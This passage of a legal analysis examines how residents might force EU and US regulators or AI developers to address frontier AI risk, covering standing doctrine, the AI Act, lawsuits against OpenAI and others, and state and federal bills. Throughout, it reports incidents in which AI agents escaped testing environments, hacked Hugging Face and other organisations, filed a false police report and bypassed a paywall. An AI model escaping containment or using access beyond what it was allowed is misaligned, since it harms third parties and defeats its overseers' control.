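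For general-purpose models, much depends on what the AI Office chooses to do. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and require a provider to reduce the risks or take the model off the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

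The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright as well as safety, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

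The most serious inquiries concern two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews, reports that the AI Office asked both companies for more information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Google disclosed a similar incident in September (Soares, 2026, in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

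Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents that occur before a model's release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission can reply that, under its 2025 guidelines, it expects providers to deal with systemic risk throughout a model's life, starting with the main training run. If the narrower reading wins, even a perfect right to complain would not help someone worried about what a model does before release.

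The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel doesn't appear to have announced a formal alert, and the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a model provider or restricted a model by early December.

None of the reports traces these inquiries to a complaint. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. That is a good argument for giving outsiders a better way to report what they know. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July. If the unit had to investigate every complaint from the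 public, it would have less time for the models it considers most worrying. The US Supreme Court accepted the same kind of argument in *Heckler*.

### Taking the Commission to court

The AI Office is part of the Commission, and national courts can't order the Commission to act. If the Office ignored the teacher, she would have to sue the Commission in the EU's own courts in Luxembourg.

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows suits against EU institutions that fail to act. A complainant would first have to call on the Commission to act. If it took no position within two months, she would have another two months to sue. But a private person can use Article 265 only if the missing decision would have been binding and either addressed to her or of "direct and individual concern" to her. The Commission would address an order to improve a risk assessment to the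 developer, so the complainant would have to show direct and individual concern. The Commission could also end the case by refusing her request, because a refusal counts as taking a position.

Challenging the refusal would raise the same problem. The Court of Justice defined individual concern in *Plaumann* (1963), in which an importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany reduce its import duty on clementines. The Court held that a decision addressed to someone else is of individual concern to a claimant only if it affects him because of attributes peculiar to him, or because of circumstances that set him apart from everyone else. The importer did not meet this test because anyone could start importing clementines.

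The teacher has even less to set her apart, since everyone in the EU faces the danger she fears. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak and that climate change affected each of them differently. The Court held that this didn't make them individually concerned. This test is stricter than the one in *Lujan*, because a concrete injury isn't enough if millions of others share it.

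The Commission would also cite *Star Fruit* (1989). A Belgian banana trader believed that French import rules broke EU law and wanted the Commission to bring proceedings against France. The Court held that, because the Commission has discretion, individuals have no right to make it take a particular position. That ruling concerned proceedings against governments, not companies, but the AI Act also leaves the Commission plenty of discretion, providing that it "may" ask for information, evaluate a model or require changes.

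A company that complains about a breach of competition law is better protected. In *Automec* (1992), an Italian car dealer complained that BMW would no longer supply it. The EU's lower court held that the Commission could give priority to more important cases, but had to examine the complaint carefully and give reasons that judges could review. A company that builds on a general-purpose AI model could claim similar treatment, because Article 89(2) gives it a "right to lodge a complaint". The comparison is imperfect because competition law sets out how the Commission must reject a complaint, and Article 89 doesn't. Still, the company has a much better argument than the teacher does.

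### The European Ombudsman

Any EU citizen or resident can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, so the teacher wouldn't need any special stake.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, filed a complaint in October 2025 about how the AI Act's energy disclosure rule was being applied (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Act requires providers to document how much energy their general-purpose models use, but the code of practice, a set of voluntary guidelines for complying with the Act, seemed to excuse them when they lacked the data. Lagodinsky asked the Commission to correct the code. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate.

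The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to respond on energy reporting and explain why it couldn't assess individual parts of the code. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the code formally, which would have made it generally valid across the EU. The July amendments then removed the power to give that approval, on the ground that such codes have "limited legal effect". That made her last question moot, but not Lagodinsky's original complaint, because providers can still rely on the code to show that they comply. The inquiry was still open in May, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and there appears to have been no result since.

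Lagodinsky got questions put to the Commission that no court would have let him ask. The teacher could similarly complain to the European Ombudsman that the AI Office had ignored her letter or given a reason that made no sense. But the Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy. In another case, she recommended that the Commission consider releasing a report on risks at the social media platform X. When the Commission didn't follow the recommendation, she found maladministration and recorded her regret.

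### The right to a clean air plan

EU law has given individuals a stronger claim to official action on air pollution. Dieter Janecek lived on Munich's ring road, about 900 metres from a monitoring station. The station recorded particle pollution above the EU's daily limit on more than the 35 days a year allowed. A directive required authorities to draw up an action plan wherever there was a risk of exceeding the limits, but Munich didn't have one. In *Janecek* (2008), the Court of Justice held that people directly concerned must be able to demand a plan in a national court. The plan only had to reduce the risk of breaches and bring pollution down gradually.

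ClientEarth used the same approach against the United Kingdom, which was then in the EU. British cities had missed the 2010 deadline for meeting nitrogen dioxide limits, and the government didn't expect London to comply until 2025. In *ClientEarth* (2014), the Court held that national judges must take any necessary measure, including an order, to make the authorities produce the plan the directive required. The UK Supreme Court ordered new plans by the end of 2015. ClientEarth had to win two more cases because the new plans were also inadequate.

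These claimants didn't have to prove that the air had made them ill, and they could sue even though the pollution affected whole cities. But they couldn't necessarily get damages. In *JP* (2022), a man from the Paris area sought €21 million from the French state for illness he blamed on pollution. The Court held that the air quality directives didn't give individuals the kind of right that entitles them to damages when a state breaks EU law, though he could still have demanded an air quality plan. A 2024 directive, which governments must put into national law by 11 December 2026, creates a right to compensation for some of these breaches.

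The teacher has none of the three things Janecek had: a measurable limit, an authority that had to act when there was a risk of exceeding it, and a national court to go to. Article 55 requires companies to assess risk but gives judges no number to check, and the Commission "may" enforce that duty but does not have to. The EU had good reasons for giving frontier models to the Commission, since 27 countries would struggle to find enough people who can evaluate them, but doing so also took the models away from the national courts, where people like Janecek can win.

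### Wording that would support a claim

A few parts of the AI Act already resemble the clean air rules. Under Article 79, a national authority with sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk "shall" evaluate it. If the authority had strong evidence that a hospital's triage software was misjudging heart attacks and did nothing, a patient could cite *Janecek* and ask a national court to order the evaluation. The authority would answer that it hadn't seen sufficient reason, a claim that is harder to check than a pollution reading.

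The Act also required every member state to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025. Only eight had notified the Commission of their contact points by March 2026, according to 高. In a country with no authority, residents would have nowhere to send an Article 85 complaint. They could argue that a national court must order the government to create one, because the duty is clear and the deadline has passed. No court appears to have decided such a claim, and judges might doubt that a missing authority directly concerns any one resident.

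For frontier models, EU legislators would have to amend the Act. The human-rights duty to regulate dangerous activities might encourage judges to read it generously, but they can't easily turn "may" into "shall". An amendment could provide that:

- the AI Office shall evaluate a model within three months if the scientific panel issues an alert about it or the provider reports a serious incident;
- it shall publish its findings, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed; and
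- anyone living in the EU may ask for an overdue evaluation, and shall receive a reasoned decision that she can challenge in court.

An alert or an incident report would serve the same purpose as the pollution limit in *Janecek*, because a judge could see that one existed without deciding how dangerous the model was. The right to a decision would deal with the obstacle to standing in *Plaumann*. Legislators can't change the treaty's test for standing, but they can require the Commission to address a binding decision to the person who asks, and people can challenge decisions addressed to them.

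The EU already does something similar for the environment. Under a regulation it amended in 2021, environmental groups can ask EU institutions to review their own acts and omissions, and can challenge the answer in court. At least 4,000 people from five or more countries can do the same together if they show a sufficient public interest. A threshold like that would protect the AI Office's small staff from thousands of separate requests, but the teacher would need thousands of others to join hers.

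With such a clause, the teacher might get a court to order an evaluation after the panel issued an alert. If the evaluation ignored the model's ability to hide its actions, she could challenge that as an obvious omission. The judges would still defer to the AI Office on technical questions, and she couldn't make the Office conclude that the model was too dangerous to sell.

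## Suing AI developers instead of the state

If no regulator will act, a resident can sue the developer and ask the judge to impose limits on the company, rather than to make an agency write a safety rule. Enforcement discretion wouldn't block her suit, because the company could carry out the order without any official having to act.

People sue AI companies largely because regulation is missing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that states and private groups have turned to lawsuits while the Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale. Florida, which was already suing OpenAI, asked a judge in September 2026 to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. In October, eight other states asked for an order barring OpenAI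 from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

State officials can sue on the public's behalf, but a private person usually needs a personal stake in the case. Tamlyn Hunt's suit against OpenAI in Hawaii failed because he couldn't show one.

### Hunt's five claims

Hunt is a lawyer who had worked on AI policy for several years and had tried without success to introduce safety legislation in Hawaii. In May 2025 he asked a federal court for an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. He wanted the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could demonstrate "comprehensive safety measures". According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, he made five claims, all under state law:

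- public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares;
- breach of the public trust, the doctrine that the *Juliana* plaintiffs also relied on;
- a defective design that made OpenAI's products unsafe;
- failure to warn people about the dangers; and
- negligent design, meaning that OpenAI took too little care.

The federal court could hear claims under state law because Hunt and OpenAI were from different states. But every plaintiff in federal court must meet the *Lujan* test, even when suing under state law.

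### Why he lacked standing

OpenAI didn't appear to dispute that AI carries some risks, and Judge Jill Otake didn't decide how serious they were. She dismissed the case because Hunt hadn't shown an injury of his own that the order would remedy.

Hunt had written that professional jobs in Hawaii "could" disappear, and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and had the "potential" to worsen inequality. Otake held that these harms were possible but not imminent, and too vague to be concrete.

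She also objected that Hunt hadn't explained how the risks would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. As worded, that requirement is stricter than the Supreme Court's. The voters in *Akins* had standing even though every other voter lacked the same information. Similarly, a person who loses her job to AI has a personal injury even if thousands of others lose theirs. But Hunt hadn't alleged that he would lose his job, so he would have failed the Supreme Court's test too.

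Hunt argued that his expertise and years of advocacy set him apart. Otake cited a 1988 decision in which the Ninth Circuit found a man's claimed "computer expertise" irrelevant to whether he had a personal stake. Hunt replied that Hawaii's supreme court accepts expertise and long involvement in an issue as a stake. Otake answered that someone who chooses a federal court must meet the stricter federal test.

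The order he wanted might also have done little good. OpenAI pointed out that other companies would still offer similar systems in Hawaii, and Otake agreed that Hunt hadn't explained how removing one company's products would solve the problem. Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where cutting part of the world's emissions was enough. Otake distinguished that case because Congress had authorised the challenge and given the claimants a procedural right, which relaxes the redressability test. No statute gave Hunt such a right.

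Otake didn't mention another difference. Drivers elsewhere don't automatically emit more carbon dioxide when American cars emit less, but if OpenAI left Hawaii, many of its users would probably switch to a rival's chatbot the same day. Hunt therefore needed evidence that the rivals were safer, or had to sue them too.

### A duty that belonged to the state

Otake let Hunt rewrite four of his claims but permanently dismissed the public trust claim. Hawaii's constitution requires "the State and its political subdivisions" to conserve natural resources, so the duty didn't apply to OpenAI. Hunt argued that government offices throughout Hawaii use OpenAI's systems, but he hadn't sued any of those offices.

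MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) summarises a July 2025 brief in which Hunt said that Hawaii's courts already had "the exact legal framework" for his case against OpenAI. He cited a 2024 settlement in which the state agreed to eliminate carbon emissions from transport by 2045. But the young people who won that settlement had sued the state's transport department. A claimant who followed their example and sued the state over AI would have the right defendant, but would also have to show that AI threatens Hawaii's land, water or other natural resources.

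Hunt had until 8 October 2025 to file a new complaint. Otake warned him that if he again failed to show standing, she might not give him another chance. She did not rule on OpenAI's argument that the whole dispute was a political question that courts should not decide. The court doesn't appear to have published a later ruling.

### Fear and money spent on it

Otake took her test for future injuries from *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, fearing that it would pick up their own calls with clients and sources. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that they lacked standing. For the feared injury to occur, the government would have to target one of their contacts, use this law instead of another power, get a special court's approval, succeed in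 intercepting the contact's communications, and catch a conversation with one of the plaintiffs.

A long causal chain can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If each of five steps were 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones had happened, all five would happen only about a third of the time. A claimant who fears a catastrophe has to argue that a developer will train a dangerous model, that the model will escape or fall into the wrong hands, that nobody will stop it, and that it will harm her.

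The *Clapper* majority acknowledged in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead of near certainty. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the interception was very likely and that courts had often heard cases where the harm was less probable. A claimant in an AI case would do much better under Breyer's approach, but would still need evidence of how likely the harm was.

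Some of the *Clapper* plaintiffs had flown abroad to talk in person instead of by phone. The majority held that they couldn't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that wasn't certainly impending. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that pays for extra computer security because it fears what a future model might do, though perhaps not to a hospital already under attack.

*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) extended this to campaigning groups. Anti-abortion doctors and their associations challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The doctors didn't prescribe the drug but said they might have to treat women who suffered complications. A unanimous Supreme Court found the connection too remote to give them standing. Justice Kavanaugh warned that otherwise firefighters could sue over weaker building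 codes. The associations had also spent money on studies and petitions against the agency's decisions, but he wrote that a group can't "spend its way into standing". Otake quoted his remark that federal courts aren't there for "concerned bystanders" and counted Hunt as one.

Someone whom a chatbot has already injured can sue the developer for damages without this difficulty in establishing standing. A group that wants to prevent a disaster can point only to its fear and what it has spent because of that fear, and federal courts accept neither as grounds for standing.

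Otake also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024) as a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. That overstates its relevance, because the plaintiffs mainly accused OpenAI and Microsoft of training AI on stolen personal data. *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now* (Brittain, 2024) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed their 204-page complaint because it was so long and cluttered that he could hardly assess the legal claims. He told them they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting" but let them file a shorter version. His two-page ruling dealt more with how the complaint was written than with who may sue.

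### The suit for a freeze

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, whose petition on deepfakes the Federal Election Commission had refused two years earlier. The groups' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

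The California nonprofits suing AI developers want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. The other would stop them from using AI to carry out or direct research into more capable systems without human control. The companies could keep selling the models they already had.

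The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a claimant borrow a breach of some other law and treat it as unfair competition. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
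- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers; and
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The fourth is the easiest to connect with existing law, since hacking is already a crime, though the companies will say they never intended any hacking. No statute forbids building a very intelligent machine, so the groups need a broader theory for that, and they argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. California normally lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if she suffers a special injury beyond what the public suffers. The groups may avoid that requirement by presenting the nuisance as unfair competition.

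Their evidence is much more specific than Hunt's. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents. It describes other agents that tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database, sent Philadelphia police a false report, and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. So the early steps in the chain that would have troubled the *Clapper* majority have already happened. The incidents don't establish the later steps, since the damage was limited and people eventually noticed.

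The groups also quote the companies' leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, which does not necessarily mean extinction. OpenAI's Sam Altman made his remark about AI and the end of the world in 2015. Anthropic's filing for investors from the week of the lawsuit may be more useful in court. In it, the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

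These warnings suit a freeze better than a ban on an existing product, because they are mostly about future systems, and the groups are trying to stop only those.

Meta declined to comment on the suit. The other companies didn't immediately reply to reporters, and no company had filed an answer in court by the next day.

### Lost money or property

The groups avoided the standing test in *Lujan* by suing in state court. That test comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies". State courts get their power from their own constitutions, and California's has no such clause. The Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that Article III doesn't bind state courts, even when they decide questions of federal law. If the companies moved this case to federal court and the judge found no standing, the judge would normally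 have to send it back to state court instead of dismissing it. Hunt, whose claims all came from state law, could have sued in a Hawaii court, where the standing rules are more generous.

California limits who can sue under its unfair competition statute. Until 2004 anyone could sue under it on behalf of the general public. One law firm used this to demand settlements from large numbers of small businesses, including car repair shops, over minor violations. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private claimant to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice.

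A small loss is enough to sue. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let shoppers sue over locks that were labeled "Made in U.S.A." but had foreign parts, because the shoppers said they wouldn't have bought the locks without the label. The resident would struggle to meet even this rule, since her fear of a future model hasn't cost her any money. If she paid for a chatbot because its developer made false promises about safety, she could complain about those promises, but her subscription would have little to do with models the company hasn't built.

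Organisations may also be able to sue based on staff time spent responding to a company's practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), an insurer had discouraged doctors from referring patients outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours helping doctors respond, and the California Supreme Court held that this time could count as lost money or property. The organisation's mission must already have existed, and it must have spent the resources responding to the practice, not preparing for a lawsuit.

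The four nonprofits rely on the same kind of loss. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A group that usually works on children's online safety could make this argument more easily than one that exists to campaign about AI, because the companies will say the second group was only doing its normal work.

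The companies can also attack the *Aetna* decision. A stated purpose of Proposition 64 was to stop lawyers from suing without a client who met the federal Constitution's requirements for an injury. A year after *Aetna*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, in which it was much less willing to let groups sue because they had spent money opposing something. California's judges don't have to follow that decision, but the companies can argue that the voters wanted them to.

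### What a public prosecutor can do

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same statute four days after the nonprofits did. He didn't have to show that he had lost anything, because the statute lets public prosecutors sue for the people of the state. He can also ask for civil penalties, which private claimants can't get.

California Attorney General Bonta's case is narrower. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits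 from them. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and it pointed to the safeguards and technical reports it had produced since the attack. The claim of being singled out would be much weaker against the nonprofits, who sued five developers.

A judge could order better containment and monitoring without deciding how far AI should advance. But the resident couldn't have made Bonta bring this case, and she can't stop him from settling it for less than she wants.

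### One judge and a national freeze

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the nonprofits' evidence of control problems substantial but the case for a court-ordered freeze considerably harder to make. He objects that the groups treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Nobody can predict everything an aircraft or a medicine will do, but regulators allow both because people can test and monitor them. The comparison only partly helps the companies, since aircraft makers and drug companies need official approval before they sell their products. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* likewise reports caution among lawyers about whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster.

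A freeze would be hard to supervise. Suppose Google finished a model that was better than its predecessor at reading medical scans and slightly worse at writing software. The judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable", and would face similar questions about every other model the five companies trained. The same problem troubled the judges in *Juliana*, but here the defendants are companies, so the judge wouldn't be directing another branch of government.

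California courts have raised a similar concern about competence. In *Samura v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (1993), an appeals court refused to let a claimant use the Unfair Competition Law to take over the general regulation of health plans. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), in which several states asked a federal judge to cap five power companies' emissions as a public nuisance. The Court held that Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency, which has scientific resources that judges lack.

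The nonprofits have a good answer to both decisions. Health plans and power stations already had a regulator with authority over the matter in dispute, but no federal or Californian agency has the power to decide whether a more capable model is safe enough to build. If the judge defers, the companies will decide for themselves. The companies could reply that California's legislature considered frontier AI and chose not to forbid it. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that judges can't use the statute against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted, but that the legislature doesn't permit conduct merely by failing to ban it.

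Courts disagree about how far nuisance law can go. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid maker, saying the trial judge had taken on policy questions that belonged to the legislature. Even the California case concerned a product that had already poisoned children, whereas a judge who halted AI development would be acting mostly on harm that hasn't happened.

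An order against all five developers would avoid the weakness in Hunt's case, since none of them could take over another's customers. It might also help them slow down together. In September 2026 other claimants accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Companies that stopped under a court order would be much safer from such a claim than companies that agreed among themselves to stop. But the order wouldn't bind developers outside the case, including those in China, and the longer it lasted, the more time they would have to catch up.

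The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way for lawsuits to deter dangerous AI development without an injunction. He argues that damages can't deter a catastrophe, because no developer could pay them and perhaps nobody would be left to claim them. He would let courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked something far worse, to account for that larger risk. Hugging Face could bring such a claim because it suffered an actual attack, but the resident would have to rely on Hugging Face to sue.

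Waldron's objection to letting judges settle policy has less force here than in *Juliana*. The nonprofits rely on a statute, so California's legislature or voters could reverse a freeze by changing the law, as voters did with Proposition 64. However, the freeze would affect people far outside California. A patient in Ohio waiting for a better diagnostic model would have no vote on the statute or say in choosing the judge.

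## Who may enforce US frontier AI laws and bills

The nonprofits suing in San Francisco have to apply a general unfair competition law to frontier AI. A statute written for AI could set out what developers must do and who can sue them if they don't. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But in California and New York only the attorney general can sue for penalties under these laws, and the leading bills in Congress also rely mainly on officials for enforcement.

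### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't require any particular safety test, so a resident can expect one only if the developer has promised it.

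Under *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2026), a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General". Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model, but the company skips the test to release a model before a rival does. A resident can send her evidence to the attorney general, but she can't sue for the penalty or make him sue.

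The resident might still be able to base a claim under the Unfair Competition Law on the breach, as the nonprofits have done with other laws. SB 53's penalty clause reserves the penalty for the attorney general but doesn't mention injunctions. Unlike California's consumer privacy law, it also doesn't expressly bar claims based on a breach under other laws. In 1998 the California Supreme Court let a private group use the Unfair Competition Law against a supermarket chain accused of selling cigarettes to children, although the ban on such sales gave private groups no right to sue. The resident would still have to show that she had lost money or property, and the developer would argue that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce SB 53.

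SB 53 may help someone already injured by a model win a negligence claim, because the legislature found that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces this finding.

The resident has more power over the few things the law requires officials to do. The Office of Emergency Services must set up a way for developers and the public to report incidents. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the office must also publish an annual summary of incidents from January 2027, and the attorney general must publish an annual report. California courts often let residents enforce a clear public duty even if they have no personal stake, so she could ask a state judge to order the reporting system or an annual report if officials failed to provide it. But the office "shall" review incident reports from developers and only "may" review those from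 the public, so she couldn't force it to review hers.

She would also struggle to find evidence. Incident reports, developers' assessments of risks from using models internally, and whistleblower reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the official digest in the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models*. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since an incident report might explain how to repeat the incident.

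Employees can sue, but only over how the company treats them. A developer may not punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes a private right of action under which a successful whistleblower can recover legal costs. The court can otherwise grant only injunctions, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), although an older California whistleblower law allows damages. An engineer fired for reporting the skipped test might get her job back, but winning wouldn't make the company carry out the test.

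### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The attorney general "may bring a civil action" for penalties, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so the attorney general again decides whether to sue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* states that the Act doesn't authorise a private right of action.

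The maximum penalty under the RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers lowered these from $10 million and $30 million in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer with worldwide revenue of $10 billion could pay at most $1 million for a first violation in New York, but up to $300 million for breaking the EU's rules on general-purpose models. With penalties this low, a large developer may worry less about a lawsuit than about the bad publicity.

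The final RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protections and third-party audits that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general labour law still protects employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct and lets them claim lost wages.

### Three proposals in Congress

Each of the three main federal proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they would control a model's release:

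| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status in early December 2026 | July bill in committee; summary of a revised version published on 19 November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who would test models | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
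| Control over release | Government may block dangerous models | Developer needs approval first | Models must meet federal standards; government may block them |

Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Trahan's office, describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could enforce. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a developer's activities in an emergency, but would not be required to.

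The July bill did contain duties for the government. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) lists a 180-day deadline for creating a confidential way to report safety incidents. If officials missed it, someone with standing could ask a court to enforce it under the Administrative Procedure Act, because creating a reporting system is a specific task. The bill would have exempted the private assessors' reports from federal freedom of information law, making it hard for the public to check their work.

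It also gave those assessors broad immunity from lawsuits, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A 2005 federal law gives almost the same immunity to companies that make emergency vaccines and medicines. A patient's family could sue an assessor who had knowingly approved a lethal model, but probably not one who had merely been careless.

Trahan has since revised the bill. In a 19 November announcement carried by Targeted News Service, she promised to release the full text later. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version, which contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

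The MONITOR Act could give the resident the most to challenge, although its sponsor presents it as a way to supervise companies. If a developer needs approval, the government has to make a decision before every release. Unless Congress excluded such suits, somebody with standing could challenge an approval that ignored an outside laboratory's warning. If the government only had the power to block a model and didn't use it, the resident would be challenging its enforcement discretion. An approval requirement would also make causation easier to show, since the company couldn't lawfully release the model without the government's permission. She would still need to prove an imminent injury of her own. Schiff introduced the bill only on 3 December, according to his news release in Targeted News Service, and Congress could still change who may challenge an approval.

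The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in controlling developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to limit how quickly capabilities grow and to require human oversight of AI research. Because the center would not have to use these powers, the resident could hardly sue it for choosing a higher limit or none. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, so even if the president signed the bill in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028.

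The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could bring a claim under that rule after an AI agent attacked its systems, perhaps without having to prove that the developer was careless. The resident couldn't do so until a model had acted against her. Trahan has proposed a separate CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Such liability may encourage developers to test their models, but it doesn't give anyone a right to demand testing.

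Neither the SAFE sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills mentions a way for the public to petition the new regulator or sue it for missing a deadline. The sponsors have time to add one because they will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill that hasn't passed lapses.

### The White House accord

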